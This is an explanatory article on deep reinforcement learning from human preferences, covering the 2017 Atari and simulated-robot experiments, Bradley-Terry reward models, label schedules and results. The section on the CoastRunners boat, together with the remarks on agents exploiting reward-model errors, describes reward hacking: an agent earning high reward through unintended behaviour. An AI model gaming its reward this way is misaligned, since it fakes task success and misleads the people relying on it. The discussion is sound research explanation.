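# Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences on Atari and simulated robotics

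## Before 2017: teaching an agent without writing a reward

Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a neural network to act by asking people which of two pieces of its behaviour they like better. Nobody has to write a formula for good behaviour or demonstrate the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up to modern systems. They trained agents to play Atari video games and move simulated robots, using people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long to define the goal. Much of the idea was already in print by 2012, but it was not yet practical for agents that need an enormous amount of training.

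### Learning from a number

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, each side has a paddle and tries to knock a ball past the other. The agent receives an *observation*, which is the current screen, usually stacked with the previous few so that the ball's direction is visible. It then picks an *action*, such as moving the joystick up or down. The *policy* is the function that turns observations into actions, and in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network. After each action the game returns a *reward*: +1 if the ball has gone past the opponent, −1 if it has gone past the agent's paddle, and 0 otherwise.

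What the agent should maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting a little less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number just below 1. Christiano and colleagues set it to 0.99 for Atari, so a point won a hundred steps later is worth about 0.37 of a point won immediately.

The network's weights start out random, so the paddle jitters and only occasionally hits the ball. The learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make actions followed by a high return more likely and actions followed by a low return less likely. Nobody tells the agent the rules of Pong, and it can learn what the designers want only through the reward.

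By 2017 researchers had two favourite testbeds for such agents. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the first, a software layer around an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent sees a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and chooses among 18 joystick actions, and its reward is usually the change in score from one frame to the next. The emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the console's normal speed. Bellemare and colleagues also valued the fact that other people had designed the games for human players, so no researcher could have shaped the tasks to suit a favourite algorithm. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks directly on the pixels of seven of these games, and Christiano and colleagues later used the same seven. The textbook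 *Learning to Play* (2026) still presents the environment as a standard benchmark set.

The second test bed is MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies that push against the ground and other objects. The agent controls the forces at the joints of a simple robot, such as a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant". The reward is a short formula based on distances, positions and velocities, and for most of these robots the goal amounts to moving in one direction as fast as possible.

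Both test beds come with a programmed reward. Researchers can hide this *true reward* from the agent and use it to measure how well the agent performs. If a person's preferences agree with the game's score, an agent that learns from those preferences should score highly, ideally close to an agent trained on the score itself. For a behaviour with no programmed reward, Christiano and colleagues could only judge the result by watching videos.

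The game score is a flawed measure of good play, though. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out that in some games an agent can raise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what human players would call the point of the game. Bellemare and colleagues had already seen a similar problem in Tennis, where a policy of doing nothing beat their learning agents because it lost no points.

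### A boat that never finishes the race

The best-known example of a reward going wrong comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the game CoastRunners, the player races a boat. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress around it, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

It did not. The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a wide circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way on the track, yet its average score was about 20 percent higher than that of human players. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. The algorithm worked correctly, but the score was the wrong reward to give it.

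Someone could fix this game by rewarding the boat for progress along the course. A similar fix is much harder to imagine for the tasks Christiano and colleagues give as examples, such as a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear what function of camera pixels and joint angles would measure whether a table is clean. A rough approximation risks failing the way the boat's reward did in the lagoon.

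OpenAI suggested three ways to avoid the problem: imitating human players, having people evaluate the agent's behaviour, and transferring a "common sense" reward learned from many similar games. It also warned of two risks with the last approach. An agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor in a setting where it is serious. And if a neural network supplies the reward, it may assign a high reward to some strange inputs for no good reason. The second risk applies to any learned reward, including one learned from people's preferences.

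### Copying, inferring and scoring

The most direct alternative to a reward is to show the agent what to do. In *behavioural cloning*, a person performs the task, and a network learns by ordinary supervised learning to predict the person's action from the situation. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a quadrotor that learned to fly along a forest trail from images taken by cameras on a hiker. But errors compound, because a small mistake takes the agent into a situation the demonstrator never encountered, where it has no training data and its next mistake is likely to be bigger. One remedy is to go back to the demonstrator for the correct actions in the situations the agent actually gets into.

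*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from demonstrations (recordings of a person doing the task) instead of copying them directly. The algorithm looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores highest, trains an agent on that reward, compares the agent's behaviour with the demonstrations, revises the reward, and repeats. Because the agent practises in the environment, it copes better with its own mistakes than an agent trained only to copy the demonstrations. The method needs more computing time, since most versions solve a complete reinforcement learning problem on every round.

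Both approaches need somebody who can do the task. That is fine for Pong, but it is a serious restriction for a robot with many joints and a body nothing like ours. A person may have no idea what forces to apply but still see at once whether the robot is walking.

A person can instead score what the agent does, as in TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009. As *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes it, a trainer watches the agent and responds to its actions with negative, neutral or positive feedback, recorded as −1, 0 or +1. A model learns to predict that feedback for any action in any situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The trainer has to judge the agent's actions well but doesn't need to be good at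 the task. In a 2018 extension that used deep networks, the agent became better at the task than the people who had trained it.

It can be hard to know what a trainer's +1 means. TAMER treats it as a fixed property of the action, but people don't always give feedback that way. They tend to praise a move while the agent is performing badly and stop once the agent makes that move every time. COACH, a rival method from 2017, therefore treats the feedback as a measure of how much better the action was than the agent's current behavior. Zhang and colleagues report that, in experiments with simulated feedback, the success of such methods depended critically on whether the feedback was the kind the algorithm assumed.

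The other difficulty is time. Christiano and colleagues note that TAMER's experiments used much simpler settings, where an agent could learn the desired behaviour fairly quickly. In some other systems of the period, including COACH, the agent learned only while a trainer was giving feedback.

### The first agents trained on comparisons

Asking an evaluator which of two behaviours is better avoids some of the problems with scores, because the evaluator doesn't need a scale or have to keep it consistent over time. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag built a line of work on such comparisons. They had swarm robotics in mind, where an engineer knows what the swarm as a whole should do but cannot say what reward a single robot should get. Their 2011 paper, *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, tested the idea on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. In each round, the robot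 carries out a policy from beginning to end, and the expert says whether this run was better than the best one so far. The program then updates its model of the expert's preferences and looks for a policy that should do better still.

The follow-up, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), describes each run by a list of numbers **u**, the fraction of time the robot spent in each of a set of typical sensor-and-motor states. The value of a run is a weighted sum, J(**u**) = **w** · **u**. The program picks weights **w** that score preferred runs higher than rejected ones by a margin, with some allowance for inconsistent answers. It then shows the expert a run that is likely to improve on the current best, judged by averaging over the weightings that still fit the expert's answers.

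APRIL needed very little human effort. On two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, it took about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which had started from a full expert demonstration. The tests were limited, though. A program stood in for the expert, and the policies were tiny networks with two inputs and either 37 or 397 weights. APRIL also valued each run by a weighted sum of the fractions of time spent in each state, so it ignored the order in which the states were visited. Christiano and colleagues say that this line of work relied on "hand-coded features". That is slightly unfair to APRIL, since a clustering algorithm extracted the states from the robot's own data, but APRIL was still restricted to a linear formula. In 2014 Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, in *Programming by Feedback*, kept the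 pairwise judgments and also allowed for the user's limited competence.

Akrour and colleagues also saw a weakness in judging whole runs. An expert might dislike a run because of one fragment, and a single verdict on the whole run does not identify that fragment. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, also from 2012, had the expert compare short stretches instead. Two policies start from the same state and run briefly, typically for 10 steps, and the expert says which stretch looks more like the desired behaviour. In a bicycle simulator, the stretches lasted 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding.

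In their model, the expert has a target policy in mind. Let d₁ and d₂ be the expected distances between each stretch and what the target policy would have done from the same starting point. The probability that the expert prefers the first stretch is Φ((d₂ − d₁)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ sets how noisy the answers are. When the two stretches are about equally far from the target, the answer is close to a coin toss. The program uses the answers to work out which target policies are plausible, and can use its remaining uncertainty to choose the next question. How much this choice helped depended on the task. On the hill-climbing car, it took more than 500 random questions to match 50 well-chosen ones, but choosing hardly helped on a swinging two-link robot, where 25 random questions were enough.

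But the expert was again a program. It compared each stretch with a target policy that Wilson and colleagues had designed by hand, and it answered by the same kind of rule that the learner assumed, which made the test favourable to the method. Christiano and colleagues doubted whether the method would work on complex tasks or with real people. Their own system borrowed the short stretches, here called *clips*, but used the answers to fit a reward rather than a target policy, and it did not need both clips to start from the same state.

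### Hundreds of hours per game

None of these systems had to deal with how much practice a deep network needs. In 2015, DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN) reached human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games after training on 200 million frames of each. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) converts that to about 924 hours of play per game, almost 500 times the two hours of practice given to the professional player DQN was compared with. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) puts the total for all 49 games at 9.8 billion frames, or roughly 5.2 years of continuous play.

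A person watching an agent train on one game at normal speed, eight hours a day, would need about 115 working days for each agent. Christiano and colleagues put the general requirement at hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and concluded that the amount of human feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. Using short clips helped them collect, by their estimate, about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, in less than ten times the human time. The larger saving came from training a separate network on the comparisons and using its output as the reward for all the play that nobody watched.

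### What "no pretrained prior" means

Much of that practice teaches the agent things a human player already knows. A *pretrained prior* is behaviour that a policy has before preference training begins, usually because it has imitated human data. The 2017 agents had no such prior. Their policies began as randomly initialised networks, so the first clips that evaluators saw showed random flailing. The network's design builds in some assumptions about images, but no knowledge of balls, paddles, enemies or falling over.

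The Atari game Frostbite, in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo, illustrates the difference. After two hours of play, an improved version of DQN was still below 3.5 percent of the professional's score, compared with about 1.5 percent for random play. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* reports that two of its authors watched about two minutes of expert play on video, could see that there was an igloo to build, and matched or beat the professional's average within 15 to 20 minutes of practice.

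Christiano and colleagues also removed other clues to the agent's goal. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score on the screen and withheld the signals for a lost life or the end of a game. In the robot tasks, they stopped ending the episode when the robot fell over, because ending it would have signaled that falling is bad.

An evaluator can only choose among behaviors the agent produces. In a game such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the first reward requires a long sequence of correct moves, a random policy may go a very long time without producing a clip that shows any progress.

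## 2017: how a reward is learned from comparisons of clips

Christiano and colleagues' agent starts with two randomly initialised neural networks, a policy and a *reward model*. The reward model takes what the agent sees and does at one moment and returns a number, which replaces the game's score. The two networks have to improve together, because a policy trained on a bad reward learns bad behaviour, and evaluators then have only that behaviour to compare.

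### Acting, comparing and fitting

Three processes run at the same time. In the acting process, the policy plays the game or moves the robot, the reward model scores every step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of those scores. The comparing process takes pairs of clips from recordings of the policy and shows them to an evaluator. The fitting process trains the reward model to agree with the evaluator's labels and sends the latest weights back to the acting process.

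The three processes run asynchronously, which matters because their speeds differ so much. Evaluators took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair of clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 labels. The evaluator spent less than an hour labeling, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

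*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the evaluator's screen for the Atari game Q*bert. Two clips play side by side above four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and can't tell. Atari clips last 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, and robot clips last 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot.

### From a choice to a probability

A label records only which clip was better, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reward for every step. To get from one to the other, the method adds up the reward model's outputs over each clip. Call the totals R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that the evaluator prefers the first clip is

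P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(R₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)), so the probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give a probability of one half. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely the stronger one is to win.

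Suppose the reward model gives one Pong clip a total reward of 2 and another a total of 1. The formula predicts that an evaluator will prefer the first clip with probability e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.389 / 10.107, or 0.731. Christiano and colleagues also assume that evaluators answer at random 10 percent of the time. Half of those random answers will favour the first clip, so the prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708.

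The *cross-entropy loss* measures how badly a prediction fits the label:

loss = −μ₁ ln P − μ₂ ln(1 − P)

The pair (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the evaluator chose the first clip and (0, 1) if they chose the second. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.708 = 0.345 if the evaluator agrees with the reward model and −ln 0.292 = 1.231 if they disagree. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the sum of these losses over the stored labels. A label that agrees with the model moves the two totals slightly further apart, while one that disagrees moves them towards each other more strongly.

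For a tie, μ₁ and μ₂ are both one half. The loss in the example would then be 0.788, and it reaches its minimum of 0.693 when the totals are equal, so training on a tie moves the totals closer together. "Can't tell" has no such effect, because the program discards the pair. Synthetic labels also include ties. In Atari games that seldom give points, both clips often have a true reward of zero, and the program standing in for the evaluator then returns a tie. Christiano and colleagues report that such ties never made up a large majority of the labels, and that they still provide a good deal of information for training the reward model as long as they aren't too common.

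### Why one wrong label does little damage

The 10 percent allowance matters much more for obvious pairs than for the example pair, where it moves the prediction only from 0.731 to 0.708. People make slips, such as pressing the wrong arrow key, at a roughly constant rate however obvious the right answer is. The plain Bradley-Terry formula does not account for this. If one clip's total is 10 points higher, the formula gives the opposite answer a chance of about 1 in 22,000. A single slip on that pair then adds a loss of 10, roughly as much as thirty labels that agree with the reward model on a pair like the example.

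With the allowance, the predicted probability of any answer cannot fall below 0.05, so no label can add more than −ln 0.05, or about 3, to the loss. The allowance has a larger effect on learning, because the weights respond to the slope of the loss, meaning how fast it changes as the gap between the totals changes. Under the plain formula, the slope for a contradicted prediction climbs towards 1 as the gap grows, so a mistaken label on an obvious pair affects the weights about as strongly as any label can. With the allowance, the slope is about 0.61 at a gap of 1, 0.11 at a gap of 5 and less than 0.001 at a gap of 10. Fitting therefore largely ignores a label that contradicts a very confident prediction, as if the label were a mistake. The drawback is that a correct label also has little effect when the reward model is confidently wrong, so the correction has to come from pairs with closer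 totals.

### From clips to single steps

The evaluator compares whole clips and never indicates which moment made one better. Because a clip's total reward is a plain sum over its steps, a label raises the reward of every step in the preferred clip by the same amount and lowers that of every step in the rejected clip. In Pong, most frames show the ball crossing the middle of the screen. These frames appear about equally often in preferred and rejected clips, so the increases and decreases largely cancel. Frames in which the ball passes the opponent's paddle appear mainly in preferred clips and keep a high reward. Steps that usually lead to something good can also gain some reward.

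Shorter clips would make this sorting easier, since each judgment would cover fewer steps. But Christiano and colleagues found that evaluators needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short clip. So they looked for the shortest length beyond which judging time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length.

The reward models are small. For the robots, the network has two layers of 64 units and takes the observation and the action as input. For Atari, the network takes the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, but not the joystick action. It passes the frames through four convolutional layers (the standard design for images) and returns one number.

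### Only differences count

No number of comparisons can determine a constant added to the predicted reward of every step. Adding 5 per step, for example, would raise the total for each 25-step Atari clip by 125, but the differences between clips would stay the same, and so would every predicted preference.

The labels do have some effect on the scale of the rewards. Doubling the totals in the example to 4 and 2 would raise the predicted preference from 0.731 to 0.881, before the allowance. The scale that fits the labels therefore depends on how consistently people choose the better clip, which is unrelated to how large a reward the learning algorithm needs. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can ruin training because the algorithm's settings suit rewards of a certain size.

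Christiano and colleagues therefore *normalise* the reward model's output so that it has an average of zero and a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. They could keep the settings that already worked with the true Atari reward by using the 0.05 value. In the follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues also used 0.05 and called the choice important for stable training.

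Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) shows how easily this step goes wrong, even when the reward model predicts preferences between clips accurately. Rahtz rebuilt the system as a side project and spent a couple of months on failed runs before tracing the trouble to the normalisation of rewards and of the pixels going into the reward model. The model's predictions had been accurate all along, so there was no obvious clue. Later Rahtz corrected a mistake in the reward model's dropout (a technique that randomly switches off units during training), and the agent's training collapsed even though the reward model's accuracy stayed the same.

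### Three reward models and the choice of questions

A neural network can memorise a few thousand labels. To limit this, Christiano and colleagues penalise large weights (L2 regularisation). They hold back a fraction 1/e of the labels, about 37 percent, and adjust the penalty during training to keep the loss on these labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training labels. A higher ratio is a sign of memorisation, so they strengthen the penalty. If the ratio is lower, the penalty may be stopping the network from learning what it could. The Atari reward model also uses dropout.

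The system also trains three reward models instead of one. Each trains on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so some labels appear several times and others not at all. The system normalises each model's output separately, and the policy learns from the average. The models' predictions should agree where the labels clearly show which behaviour is better, but may well differ elsewhere.

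The program uses those disagreements to choose which pairs of clips to show the evaluator. It first draws ten times as many pairs as it will show. According to the published version by Christiano and colleagues, these come from the agent's latest play. Each of the three reward models predicts the probability that the evaluator will prefer the first clip, and the program keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. A pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 is a strong candidate. If all three predictions are 0.5, the models all rate the clips about equally good, so the variance is zero and the pair ranks last.

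Christiano and colleagues call choosing pairs by disagreement a crude approximation. Ideally the program would ask the question whose answer would help the agent most, and the models may disagree about a clip only because it shows odd behaviour that the agent will rarely repeat. In some of their own tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit on Atari and dropped the ensemble, which had also slowed the reward model's updates. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) report more favourable results on robots in *PEBBLE*. They compared random pairs with pairs chosen by disagreement and with pairs whose predicted preference was closest to 50-50. Both methods beat random selection for a four-legged walking robot, but neither helped on two simpler robots. Choosing the questions seems to help on some hard tasks, and the rest of the method works without it.

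### When the labels arrive

The first labels compare clips of a random policy. They make up a quarter of all labels for the robots, or 175 in a run with 700, and number 500 for Atari. The Atari reward model trains on these first labels 200 times before the policy starts to learn. Otherwise, the policy might learn bad behavior from an untrained reward model and never recover.

After that, the program asks less and less often. For the robots, the rate of labelling after T frames is proportional to

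2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

so it has halved after two million frames. The Atari schedule uses five million instead and falls in steps, reaching about a tenth of its starting rate after 45 million frames. Christiano and colleagues were balancing two needs: a decent reward model at the outset, and fresh labels for the new situations an improving agent gets into. An agent that has learned to return the ball in Pong will see rallies that never occurred in its first clips, and stopping the labels early can let it exploit the reward model's mistakes. With human evaluators the schedule was only approximate, because contractors worked at uneven rates.

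In Atari, the fitting process also keeps only the latest 3,000 labels and cycles through them continuously, so that new labels have enough weight when the agent's behaviour has changed. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the 500 judgments on random play have been discarded.

### Learning from a reward that keeps changing

Each new batch of labels changes the reward model, so an action that once earned a high reward may later earn a low one. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward. Christiano and colleagues wanted algorithms that could handle a changing one, so they chose *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the policy's action probabilities directly.

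The Atari experiments used *advantage actor-critic* (A2C). Sixteen copies of the game run in parallel for five steps each. The algorithm estimates which actions turned out better than expected, makes them more likely, then repeats with fresh play. The simulated robotics experiments used *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can change the policy. Both methods are *on-policy*, meaning they learn from what the current policy has just done, so they soon stop using rewards from an outdated reward model.

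The obvious alternative to policy gradients was DQN, the algorithm behind DeepMind's earlier Atari results. DQN is *off-policy*, which lets it store past experience in a *replay buffer* and learn from it many times. This makes better use of the experience, but the stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes. Lee and colleagues recalculate the reward of every stored step each time they update the reward model, and they found that this made learning much more stable. Ibarz and colleagues store no rewards in the buffer and use the reward model to supply them. They trained a DQN-based agent on Atari this way, with success comparable to that of the 2017 system. Policy gradients were therefore a sensible choice in 2017 but not an essential one. Their disadvantage is that they need more experience, and Lee and colleagues argue that an algorithm that needs more experience also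 needs more human feedback.

A changing reward also calls for more exploration. A policy that has settled on one way of moving will produce few clips of anything else, even after the reward model starts giving other movements higher rewards. For TRPO, Christiano and colleagues added an *entropy bonus*, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. This was the only setting they changed in either of the two reinforcement learning algorithms.

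### Hints taken out of the environments

An agent can learn a task without any help from the labels if the environment reveals the goal. The least obvious way this happens is through the condition that ends an episode. The documentation for *imitation*, an open-source library of reward-learning algorithms, gives two standard examples. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, it drives a car up a hill, and the episode ends at the top. The library's developers point out that a reward model can solve either task by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. A reward of +1 at every step leads the CartPole agent to keep the pole up so that the episode lasts longer, while −1 at every step leads the MountainCar agent to drive to the top to end the episode.

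The constant that comparisons cannot reveal also causes problems when episodes can differ in length. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of an agent that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding two points to every step leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, but the agent now gains by staying away from the goal forever. If every episode has the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every return and does no harm. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers in the field so often fix the length of episodes.

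The 2017 agents saw no such endings. In the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced them with a penalty in the true reward for leaving the permitted range, and the agent had to learn about that penalty from the labels. When a program supplied the labels for Atari, it also counted a penalty in place of the ending in every game except Pong.

Besides the score, the researchers blanked out the number of remaining enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. A reward model could have learned to read these displays instead of what good play looks like.

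One change affected the true reward rather than the agent's view of the task. The standard robot tasks subtract points for large torques, which means driving the joints hard. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because people can't see torque in a video, so the agent would have lost points for something human labels could not teach it to avoid.

### Hints left in the instructions

The evaluators, by contrast, had written instructions, which Christiano and colleagues print in full. Most were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, because short clips often don't make clear what a game is about. The instructions then described good and bad play in a line or two. For Pong, these lines put the game's scoring into words. For BeamRider, they described shooting enemy ships as good and getting shot as "very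 bad", which roughly indicated how to weigh one against the other.

The robot instructions ranked what evaluators should look for. For the one-legged Hopper, evaluators were to consider movement to the right first, treat moving left as worse than standing still, and use the height of the robot's centre to decide near-ties. For the four-legged Ant, they were to prefer an upright robot, or failing that one with its centre as high as possible, and to compare speed only when both robots were upright or neither was. Christiano and colleagues think this preference for standing upright is why human labels worked better than synthetic ones on the Ant. The Breakout instructions also told evaluators to look for the paddle hitting the ball, although the game gives points only for breaking blocks.

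Nobody wrote a reward function, but the human evaluators had a short, clear description of the task and, for several of the robots, of which parts mattered most. This information reached the agent only through their labels. The experiments with people therefore don't show how well the method would work if evaluators had to work out for themselves what good behaviour is.

The instructions also told people to choose the clip "in which better things happen", considering only what they saw and ignoring how the agent had got into its situation. An agent that died during the clip counted as bad, but one already dead when the clip began counted as average. These rules were partly practical, because the two clips almost never start from the same state and one agent may have been luckier beforehand. They also match the Bradley-Terry formula, which compares only the rewards collected within each clip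 and doesn't count a promising position at the end.

Left to themselves, people may not judge that way. Knox and colleagues give the example of one car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car earns more reward within its clip because nothing bad has happened to it yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to *regret*, which is how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones available. They collected preferences for a simple delivery game on a grid through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Regret predicted those preferences better than summed reward did, and it also led to better policies.

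Instructions can shift the answers, though. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of delivery game and taught some participants to compare clips by summed reward and others by regret. Each group's preferences moved significantly towards the rule it had learned. Rewording the question alone had a weaker effect, which was significant only for some rules and settings. When participants moved to a new game, training in summed reward still had an effect but training in regret did not, possibly because regret is harder to work out and the participants were tired.

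Telling the 2017 evaluators to judge only what happened in the clip may have made their labels fit the formula better than their spontaneous preferences would have. Christiano and colleagues report no test of other wordings of the instruction, so the size of this effect is unknown.

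## 2017: results on simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, where they knew the true reward and could measure how well an agent had learned. They then taught agents three behaviours, including a backflip, that no benchmark rewarded, and judged the results by watching the agents.

On each benchmark task, the researchers trained some agents on people's labels, some on synthetic labels, and some directly on the true reward. The synthetic labels came from a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, so they contained no mistakes. The aim was to come close to the performance of the agents trained on the true reward while using much less information.

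In the Atari experiments, evaluators watch 11,000 clips of 25 steps each to provide 5,500 labels. That is 275,000 steps, or about 0.55 percent of the 50 million the agent plays. Leike and colleagues put the share at around 0.1 percent, which is too low for a full Atari run.

### Eight robots and 700 labels

Two of the robot tasks involve keeping either one pendulum or two linked ones upright on a moving cart. The single pendulum is included for comparison because it is about as hard as the problems in earlier work on human feedback. In Reacher, an arm has to bring its tip to a target. The other five robots, Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant, have to travel.

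With 700 labels, agents nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight tasks, though their learning was less stable and varied more. Human labels were usually only slightly less useful than synthetic ones, ranging from half as useful to equally useful depending on the task. On the Ant task, however, human labels were clearly better because people preferred the robot to be upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

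These rewards were fairly easy to learn. Each is at most a quadratic function of quantities such as position and speed, and Christiano and colleagues say a simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks alone. They used a neural network so that the same system could also learn goals nobody had a formula for.

The method did less well in a later test by Lee and colleagues, who rebuilt it with PPO, a newer policy-gradient algorithm, and ran it ten times on each of three tasks: a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged walker. Even with 1,400 or 2,100 synthetic labels, it did not match PPO trained on the true reward. The tasks came from a different benchmark, and Lee and colleagues had less reason to optimise the 2017 method because it was a baseline for their own, although they gave it more labels than their own method received. Still, whether the 2017 method nearly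 matches training on the true reward seems to depend on the robot and the learning algorithm, and 700 labels will not always be enough.

### How labels can beat the score behind them

With 1,400 synthetic labels, the robots did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is odd because the program derived every label from the true reward, and the labels contain only part of its information. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2017) argued that agents trained on these labels should do strictly worse, found the paper's explanation unsatisfactory, and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

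That explanation is *reward shaping*, which means rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. A reward model trained on comparisons of whole clips tends to give some reward to whatever usually comes before something good. An agent can learn faster from a reward that arrives early, even if it adds no new information about the goal. While rebuilding the system, Rahtz got the impression from watching a graph that a reward model trained on synthetic labels gave a small reward in Pong whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game gives no points for that.

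Shaping would answer the reviewer's objection, but Christiano and colleagues did not test it. They also allowed that the small advantage at 1,400 labels might come from a change in the relative scale of the rewards or from the entropy bonus, which encourages the agent to explore. They describe adding that bonus when an agent learned from the reward model. If the agents trained on the true reward did not get it, they had a disadvantage unrelated to labels. The result is therefore weak evidence that learned rewards are better than programmed ones.

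Another NIPS reviewer suspected that people add their own reward shaping, because they judge how promising a situation is as well as how much reward the agent earns in it. The Atari results include a much clearer example of this.

### Seven Atari games

The label counts that Christiano and colleagues give for their Atari agents with synthetic feedback (350, 700 and 1,400) cannot be right. Atari training began with 500 labels on random play, and the same passage discusses results from 3,300 labels. The counts match those given for the robots, so the sentence is probably left over from the robot experiments. Ibarz and colleagues, who compared their own 2018 scores with the earlier ones, list the 2017 results under 5,500 and 3,300 labels. They don't say whether those labels were human or synthetic, but the score of 0 in the racing game Enduro fits only the synthetic runs, because the agent with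 human labels did well there.

| Game | Score with 3,300 synthetic labels | Score with 5,500 synthetic labels | Compared with training on the game's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | equal or close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | equal or close |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | close in the end, but slower |
| Q*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | well short |
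| Space Invaders | not listed | not listed | short |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | both struggle |

The best possible score in Pong is 21, so an agent averaging 20 loses about one point per game. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the extra 2,200 labels more than doubled the score. Breakout agents scored 20 at both label counts in the table and reached 50 "with enough labels", which apparently means more than 5,500. In Space Invaders, the agents often got past the first level but never caught up with agents trained on the score.

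An agent can come close to ordinary reinforcement learning and still play poorly. In Seaquest, the agent trained on labels scored about 1,200, while the experienced game tester whose play Ibarz and colleagues recorded averaged about 74,000. The agent trained on the game's own score was nearly as far behind the tester. The comparison between the two agents measures how much score is lost by learning from labels, and that loss could only be small in Seaquest because ordinary reinforcement learning also scored low.

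### What people's labels did on Atari

People gave 5,500 labels for each game. On most games, the agent did as well as or slightly worse than one trained on 5,500 synthetic labels. It often did about as well as one trained on 40 percent fewer, or 3,300, and in those cases a human label was worth roughly 0.6 of a synthetic one.

Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. People made mistakes, different contractors labelling the same run sometimes disagreed, and they worked at uneven rates, so many labels might cover one brief stage of the agent's learning and few the next. The uneven rates came from how the researchers organised the work, and better scheduling could reduce the problem.

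Training with human labels worked worst on Q*bert, where the agent never learned to finish the first level. Another agent trained on 5,500 synthetic labels came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the reward model and learning algorithm could handle the game, and the problem must have been the human labels or an unlucky run. Christiano and colleagues think that short clips of Q*bert can be confusing and hard to judge. This would not affect the synthetic labels, which a program produced by adding up points.

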